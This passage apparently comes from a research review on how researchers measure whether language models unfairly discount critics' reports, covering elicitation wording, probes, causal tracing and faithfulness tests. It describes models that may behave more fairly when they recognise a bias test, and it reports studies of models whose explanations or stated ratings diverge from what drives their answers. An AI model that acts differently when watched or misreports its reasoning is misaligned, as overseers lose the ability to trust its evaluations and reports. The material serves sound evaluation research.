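Small changes in wording can alter the size of an effect. Atwell and colleagues reran part of their experiment on the small Llama model with different verbs. The total shift towards the user's opinion was 0.48 when the user "thinks" something and 1.11 when the user is "pretty sure" of it. Some of the increase may be reasonable, since a confident opinion can be better evidence. Researchers who paraphrase evaluation reports should therefore preserve the evaluator's expressed confidence and check that any discount appears across several wordings.

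A model's measured error also depends on how researchers ask for a probability. When Atwell and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 for a probability directly, its typical error against its own benchmark was 0.27. When they asked how many times out of ten it would call the statement true, the error was 0.50. The second question requires the model to predict its own behavior rather than judge the claim.

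Repeated sampling reduces random variation, but the samples should come from separate conversations. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answer the same multiple-choice question many times in one conversation. Its average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled, although it had received no new information. Asking for a probability before and after a report could produce a similar shift. Researchers therefore also need conversations in which they ask twice with an irrelevant message in between, so that they can subtract the change that occurs without a report from the change that occurs with one.

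Researchers can estimate how many conversations they need from how much the answers vary. With 50 conversations in each of two conditions and a standard deviation of 0.10, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of 0.02, which is small enough to detect a gap of 0.08. Fifty different reports are better than one report shown 50 times, because a model may react oddly to one text in a way that doesn't reflect how it treats critics in general.

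### Models that recognize the test

A model that recognizes an experiment on bias may behave more fairly than usual. Imran and colleagues suggest that this will become harder to prevent as models get better at inferring things from small clues. The crossed experiment contains some obvious clues, since few ordinary users ask for an evaluator's reporting rates just before showing its report.

Researchers can hide the comparison by showing the model only one evaluator in each conversation. They can also place the report among other documents in a realistic task, such as advising a hospital on whether to buy a system, and make the question about the flaw one of several. This leaves out the questions about reporting rates, so researchers have to get the rates from other conversations or from a stated track record.

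Testers can estimate how much recognizing a test changes a model's answers by telling the model, in some conversations, that the task tests its fairness towards evaluators. If the model discounts evaluators' reports only when it hasn't been told, it can control the discounting, and finding none in an obvious test would be weak evidence of fairness. If telling the model makes no difference, either awareness has little effect or the model had already recognized the test.

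### Whether the model uses the probabilities it states

The crossed experiment assumes that a model's stated probabilities guide what it does. Atwell and colleagues call these probabilities "behavioral commitments" and avoid claiming that they correspond to anything inside the model. They argue that a model whose stated probabilities are inconsistent can't give good advice, whatever happens inside it. Imran and colleagues instead measured the probabilities that models assign to words, and say it is unclear whether these match the beliefs a model would act on.

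One test is to ask a model related questions and check how well its answers agree. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) uses this agreement to estimate whether the model has a structured belief. A model that gives a flaw a probability of 0.41 should also give "no flaw" 0.59, and should expect about 41 of 100 systems with the same evidence to have the flaw. If its answers are widely inconsistent, the 0.41 may be little more than a number produced for that question.

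Researchers can also infer a probability from the model's decisions. Suppose that releasing a flawed system would cost a company $100,000, and that the company could instead pay to delay the release and fix any flaw. A model that advises the company to minimize its expected cost should recommend the delay if it costs less than $100,000 times the probability of a flaw. The researchers vary the cost of the delay between conversations and find the amount at which the model's recommendation changes. If the model's stated probability is 0.41 after it reads the critic's report, that amount should be $41,000. If it's $33,000, the model is discounting the report in its advice but not in its stated probability.

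A model might also stop recommending the delay at $33,000 because it dislikes delays. The researchers can check this by giving it a case with no evaluator, in which 41 of 100 similar systems had the flaw. If it recommends the delay at prices up to $41,000 in that case, a general dislike of delays can't explain its advice after the critic's report.

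## What reasoning traces and internal activations show

If a model answers 0.33 after the critic's "flaw" report when its own figures warranted 0.41, we can tell from the answer that it is too low, but not why. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and in this text, called the reasoning trace, a model may mention that the critic is hostile. Researchers who have a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) can also record its activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text).

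Reasoning traces and internal activations can both mislead. A trace may include a doubt that had no effect on the model's answer, or omit one that did, and activations may contain information that the model never used.

### An impossible statistic among four sources

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested whether models act on flaws that they are able to notice. Six models read invented workplace chats in which four sources gave estimates of a number, such as the share of customers a company keeps. The sources were a senior colleague, an outside institution, a third party and an analyst. Each model then gave its own estimate. The researchers measured the analyst's influence with an index adapted from the weight of advice:

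index = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (analyst's estimate − average of the other sources)

If the analyst says 75% and the others average 46%, a model that answers 65% has an index of 0.66.

In some chats, the analyst gave only an estimate. In others, the analyst also described a plausible method, with a valid 95% confidence interval of 72% to 78% from 2,400 accounts. A third version had the same method but an interval of 74.97% to 75.03%, which would require millions of accounts. Chats about advertising contained a p-value smaller than the experiment could produce. Chats about disease contained a correlation of 0.97, when measurement error should have kept it below about 0.75.

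When Pradhan and Goley showed the models the analyst's claim alone and asked for statistical problems, all six identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time. Five identified the impossible correlation at least 75% of the time, but GPT-5.4 did so only 20% of the time. No model identified the problem with the p-value more than 23% of the time. The models also criticized every valid claim, so a complaint was informative only if it named the right fault.

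In the chats, when the analyst disagreed with everyone else, adding valid statistics to the method increased the analyst's influence on the models, and adding impossible statistics increased it about 74% as much. Pradhan and Goley argue that a rational reader would give impossible statistics no more credit than no statistics at all.

Some models met that standard when the flaw was obvious. In the chats about customers, Claude Opus 4.5 gave the analyst 60% of the total influence whether the analyst reported the impossible interval or no statistics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 also treated the two versions almost identically. The chats about disease are better evidence of a failure, because all six models gave the analyst more influence with the impossible correlation than with a valid one, although five of them usually caught the error when they reviewed the claim alone. Part of this gap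 may come from the question, because the models had to look for statistical problems in the reviews and estimate a number in the chats.

Disclosing a conflict of interest moved the index by only 0.018 on average, while adding a plausible method and valid statistics to a bare estimate moved it by 0.445. The 0.445 figure comes only from chats with a single analyst, where a disclosure moved the index by 0.056. The disclosures were also indirect. One said of a company, "They came in on the B", meaning that it had invested in an earlier funding round. Another said that the analyst had presented the same model at a conference, which isn't a conflict of interest. The experiment therefore doesn't show that models ignore a conflict they have recognized.

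### Doubts that models write down

The five models with readable traces rarely questioned the impossible statistics, doing so in 0.6% to 29% of traces, depending on the model and topic. When they did, they still endorsed the analyst in 32% to 96% of cases. In one trace, Opus called the interval "extraordinarily narrow", then adopted the analyst's 75% exactly. Another language model classified the traces, and it agreed only moderately with a human about which ones questioned the statistics.

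Questioning a statistic and then endorsing its source can be reasonable. The interval might be a typing error in a sound analysis, in which case the reader should ignore it and keep the estimate. To find out whether the doubt affected the answer, researchers have to compare that answer with the one the model gives when the analyst reports no interval. Similarly, a model could write "this critic may be biased" in its trace and then give a final probability of 0.33, 0.41 or 0.77.

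Pradhan and Goley also tried to make the models more careful. A general instruction to evaluate all sources critically had little effect, but a checklist of the kinds of error to look for had a much larger one. The table gives the index for each model when the analyst stood alone.

| Model | Impossible, no checklist | Valid, no checklist | Impossible, checklist | Valid, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
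| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.54 |

Pradhan and Goley conclude that such prompts produce blanket skepticism, because models that trusted impossible statistics less also trusted valid ones less. Their figures support a milder conclusion, since the checklist somewhat reduced the influence of valid analyses in three models but widened the gap between valid and impossible statistics in all six. The checklist was also unrealistic, because its writer had to know which errors to expect.

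### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple formula that predicts a property of a text from a model's activations. To build one, researchers could show a model many reports from critics and many from institutes, average the activations for each group, and subtract the institutes' average from the critics'. This gives a direction, and the further a new report's activations lie along it, the more the report resembles those from critics. Researchers often score a probe by the chance that it gives a higher reading to a random text of one kind than to a random text of the other. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

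Pradhan and Goley built probes for Qwen and OLMo, training each on one topic and testing it on another so that it couldn't rely on one topic's vocabulary. Probes for whether the analyst's method suited the task scored 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo. Probes for whether the statistics were valid scored 0.52 and 0.56, close to chance. When the models received only the claim, probes for valid statistics scored 0.87 and 0.88.

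Pradhan and Goley infer that the chats suppressed the models' information about validity. But the scores of 0.87 and 0.88 count a probe as successful even if it is consistently wrong. For instance, a probe trained on the disease claims ranked the valid and impossible customer claims in exactly the wrong order. So the models had no single internal sign for "impossible statistic", even for claims presented in isolation. In the chats about customers, a probe trained and tested on that topic alone scored 0.995 in OLMo, so the activations did distinguish the two intervals, though the probe may have detected only the extra digits in 74.97.

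A probe for distrust of critics could go wrong in the same way, by responding to the length or angry tone of critics' reports rather than to distrust. In Pradhan and Goley's chats, the unsuitable methods had shorter descriptions. When the researchers removed the effect of length, the score for OLMo's method probe fell from 0.92 to 0.79.

### Causal tracing

Probes show that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. Causal tracing tests whether the model uses it, in three steps:

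1. Researchers run the model normally and record its activations and its answer.
2. They run it again with random noise added to some of the words, such as the analyst's description of the method, which changes the answer.
3. They repeat the noisy run, but restore the original activations for chosen words at one layer (one stage of the model's processing).

If the original answer returns, the restored activations carried information that the model used. The measure is:

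share recovered = (answer after restoring − noisy answer) / (original answer − noisy answer)

Pradhan and Goley traced Qwen on all three topics and OLMo on one. The words describing the analyst's method and statistics mattered most in the lower layers. They had a large effect when the analyst stood alone and almost none when most of the other sources agreed with the analyst. Results were nearly identical for valid and impossible statistics, so the tracing found no sign of a correction for the impossible ones. But the researchers made the models answer immediately, so the results don't show what happens during written reasoning.

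Researchers could apply the same method to the critic's name. If adding noise to the name raised the model's answer from 0.33 to 0.41, and restoring the name's activations brought it back to 0.33, the name would be causing the discount. The discount could still be warranted, because a model that correctly allows for the critic's false alarms also has to use the name.

### A discount in the model or in its answer

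A model might rate a critic's motives politely even if it internally represents the critic as hostile. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) developed a way to look for this difference. They gave Gemma 4 12B a story about a physician who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services he never provided. In some versions, the physician reports the colleague. The model rated statements about the physician's motives from 1 to 6, and the researchers applied a probe to its activations just before it answered.

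Wu and Shi put the two readings on a common scale, set using short texts about everyday events. A 1 is the average reading for texts that state the motive outright, and a 0 is the average for texts that state an opposite motive. The table gives the results when the physician went to the authorities.

| Motive | Internal reading | Model's rating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.66 | 1.26 | +0.61 |
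| Concern for others | 0.08 | 0.75 | +0.67 |
| Self-interest | −0.15 | −0.17 | −0.03 |
| Intent to harm | 0.16 | 0.01 | −0.15 |

The differences for duty and concern for others were statistically significant, but the other two were not. People who read the same story saw more self-interest and malice in the physician than the model did, and less concern for others. Wu and Shi conclude that these differences between the model and human readers have separate causes. The model reported little malice because it represented little, but it reported more virtue than it represented.

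The probe for intent to harm responded as expected when the story gave the physician a grudge. The probe's reading rose by 0.24, and the model's rating of intent to harm rose by 0.20. When the story made the two physicians rivals for a job, the model's rating of self-interest rose by 0.50, but the reading on the self-interest probe rose by only 0.03. The model must have registered the rivalry somewhere, or its rating would not have changed, so a low reading on this probe is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent self-interest.

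Wu and Shi also changed the activations directly, by adding some of the difference between activations for texts that state a motive and for texts that state its opposite. Adding this direction raised the model's rating of intent to harm to the human level, which shows that the direction can affect the answer. It also raised the ratings of self-interest and even concern for others, so the direction was not specific to malice.

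Applying this method to a model's judgments of evaluators would help researchers decide where to correct a bias. If the model's activations and answers both indicate that it judges a critic to be hostile, correcting only the answers would leave that judgment in place, and it could still affect other tasks. If only the answers are biased, correcting them might be enough. The study provides little evidence about how models treat critics. A whistleblower resembles a critic in reporting bad news, and the model was not quick to infer malice, but the story presented the fraud as fact and gave no reason to doubt it.

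### Explanations that come after the judgment

Instead of reading activations, a researcher could ask the model why it discounted a report. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested how reliable such explanations are. Five small language models judged pairs of summaries, which in most tests were paraphrases of each other. The researchers then changed only the labels, for example by attributing one summary to a language model and the other to an older program.

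The judges' explanations changed heavily when the labels changed, even when their verdicts stayed the same. This doesn't prove the explanations were false, because almost any change to a prompt can alter a model's wording. Some explanations also echoed the labels, which is more revealing. Among cases with an unchanged verdict, Mistral-7B's explanations echoed the labels about 43% of the time, compared with 10% or less for three of the other judges.

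In another test, the judges first saw false labels and then learned the true ones. They changed their verdicts 76% to 85% of the time, although the summaries were the same. When the judges had to write notes with quotations from the texts and then score the summaries only from those notes, the rate fell to between 5% and 22%. Part of this drop may reflect more ties, since with no labels, judges that used notes declared most of the equivalent pairs equal, while judges that didn't almost always picked a winner. Tapwal and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these results.

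A model can also describe a bias fluently and still have it. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three short texts about happiness to their writers, aged 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old had written the most formal one. DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time, below the 33% expected from guessing, and its average confidence was 88%. After learning the correct answers, it used a word like "stereotype" or "stereotyping" in 68 of 114 explanations. Claude Fable 5, which was right 94% of the time, used such a word in 18 of 96.

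Lee concludes that the model that described the bias most fluently was also the most governed by it. DeepSeek had more mistakes to explain than Claude, but this can't fully account for the difference between them, because GPT-4o was right only 25% of the time and used such a word in 2 of 114 explanations. DeepSeek's diagnosis isn't evidence that the model can observe its own reasoning, because anyone who compared its guesses with the true ages could have written the same explanation. The diagnosis may still have been correct, since Lee chose texts that defied stereotypes about age. Lee counted words and did not check each explanation, and three texts are too few to show how common the problem is.

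### Errors that a model can't report

In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, Agolli (2026) argues that a model can become less accurate by changing its answer, even after admitting that it treated a critic unfairly. An agent is epistemically akratic if it believes something while also believing that its evidence doesn't justify that belief. Philosophers often treat this as irrational, but Agolli replies that the process that keeps a belief may use information unavailable to the process that judges it.

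In Agolli's example, a reliable reviewer has warned an agent about 1,000 of its conclusions. The reasoning was sound for 100 of them and defective for 900. The agent has an internal signal, which it can't report, that is present for 95 of the sound conclusions and 45 of the defective ones. It earns a point for each sound conclusion it keeps and loses a point for each defective one. An agent that gives up every conclusion scores 0, one that keeps them all scores −800, and one that keeps only those with the signal scores 50.

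The agent also uses other information to assess its own conclusions, and it correctly assesses 920 of the 1,000. But it judges unsound 101 of the conclusions it would keep if it followed the signal, and 57 of those were sound. If it withdrew all 101, its score would drop from 50 to 37. An assessment that is right 92% of the time overall can therefore be wrong in most of the cases where it would change the agent's decision. Agolli recommends checking a conclusion after a negative assessment rather than automatically withdrawing it.

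Nobody has shown that any current model works this way, as Agolli acknowledges. The closest evidence comes from Orgad and colleagues, who trained a classifier on one model's activations to separate the model's correct answers from its errors. The classifier scored 0.85, while the model's own judgments scored 0.74. But the study measured whether answers were correct, and Agolli's argument depends on a signal of whether the reasoning was sound.

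A model may move its estimate to 0.33 after reading a critic's report, then give 0.41 as the figure it should have moved to. The lower estimate may reflect a prejudice, or it may reflect a real weakness in the report that the model can't describe. Researchers can find out which by comparing the model's estimates for many such reports with how the evaluated systems later behaved.

### Models whose activations outsiders can't see

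Most of this internal evidence comes from open-weight models. Pradhan and Goley tested the answers of four closed models but could probe only Qwen and OLMo. Wu and Shi found similar ratings of the physician's motives in four closed Claude models, but couldn't tell whether those ratings had the same internal causes as Gemma's. Findings from an open model may not carry over to a closed one, because two models can discount a critic by the same amount even if one represents the critic as hostile and the other only underreacts to evidence.

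The developer of a closed model can probe and trace it. Outsiders would then have to decide how far to trust the developer's report on its own model's bias.
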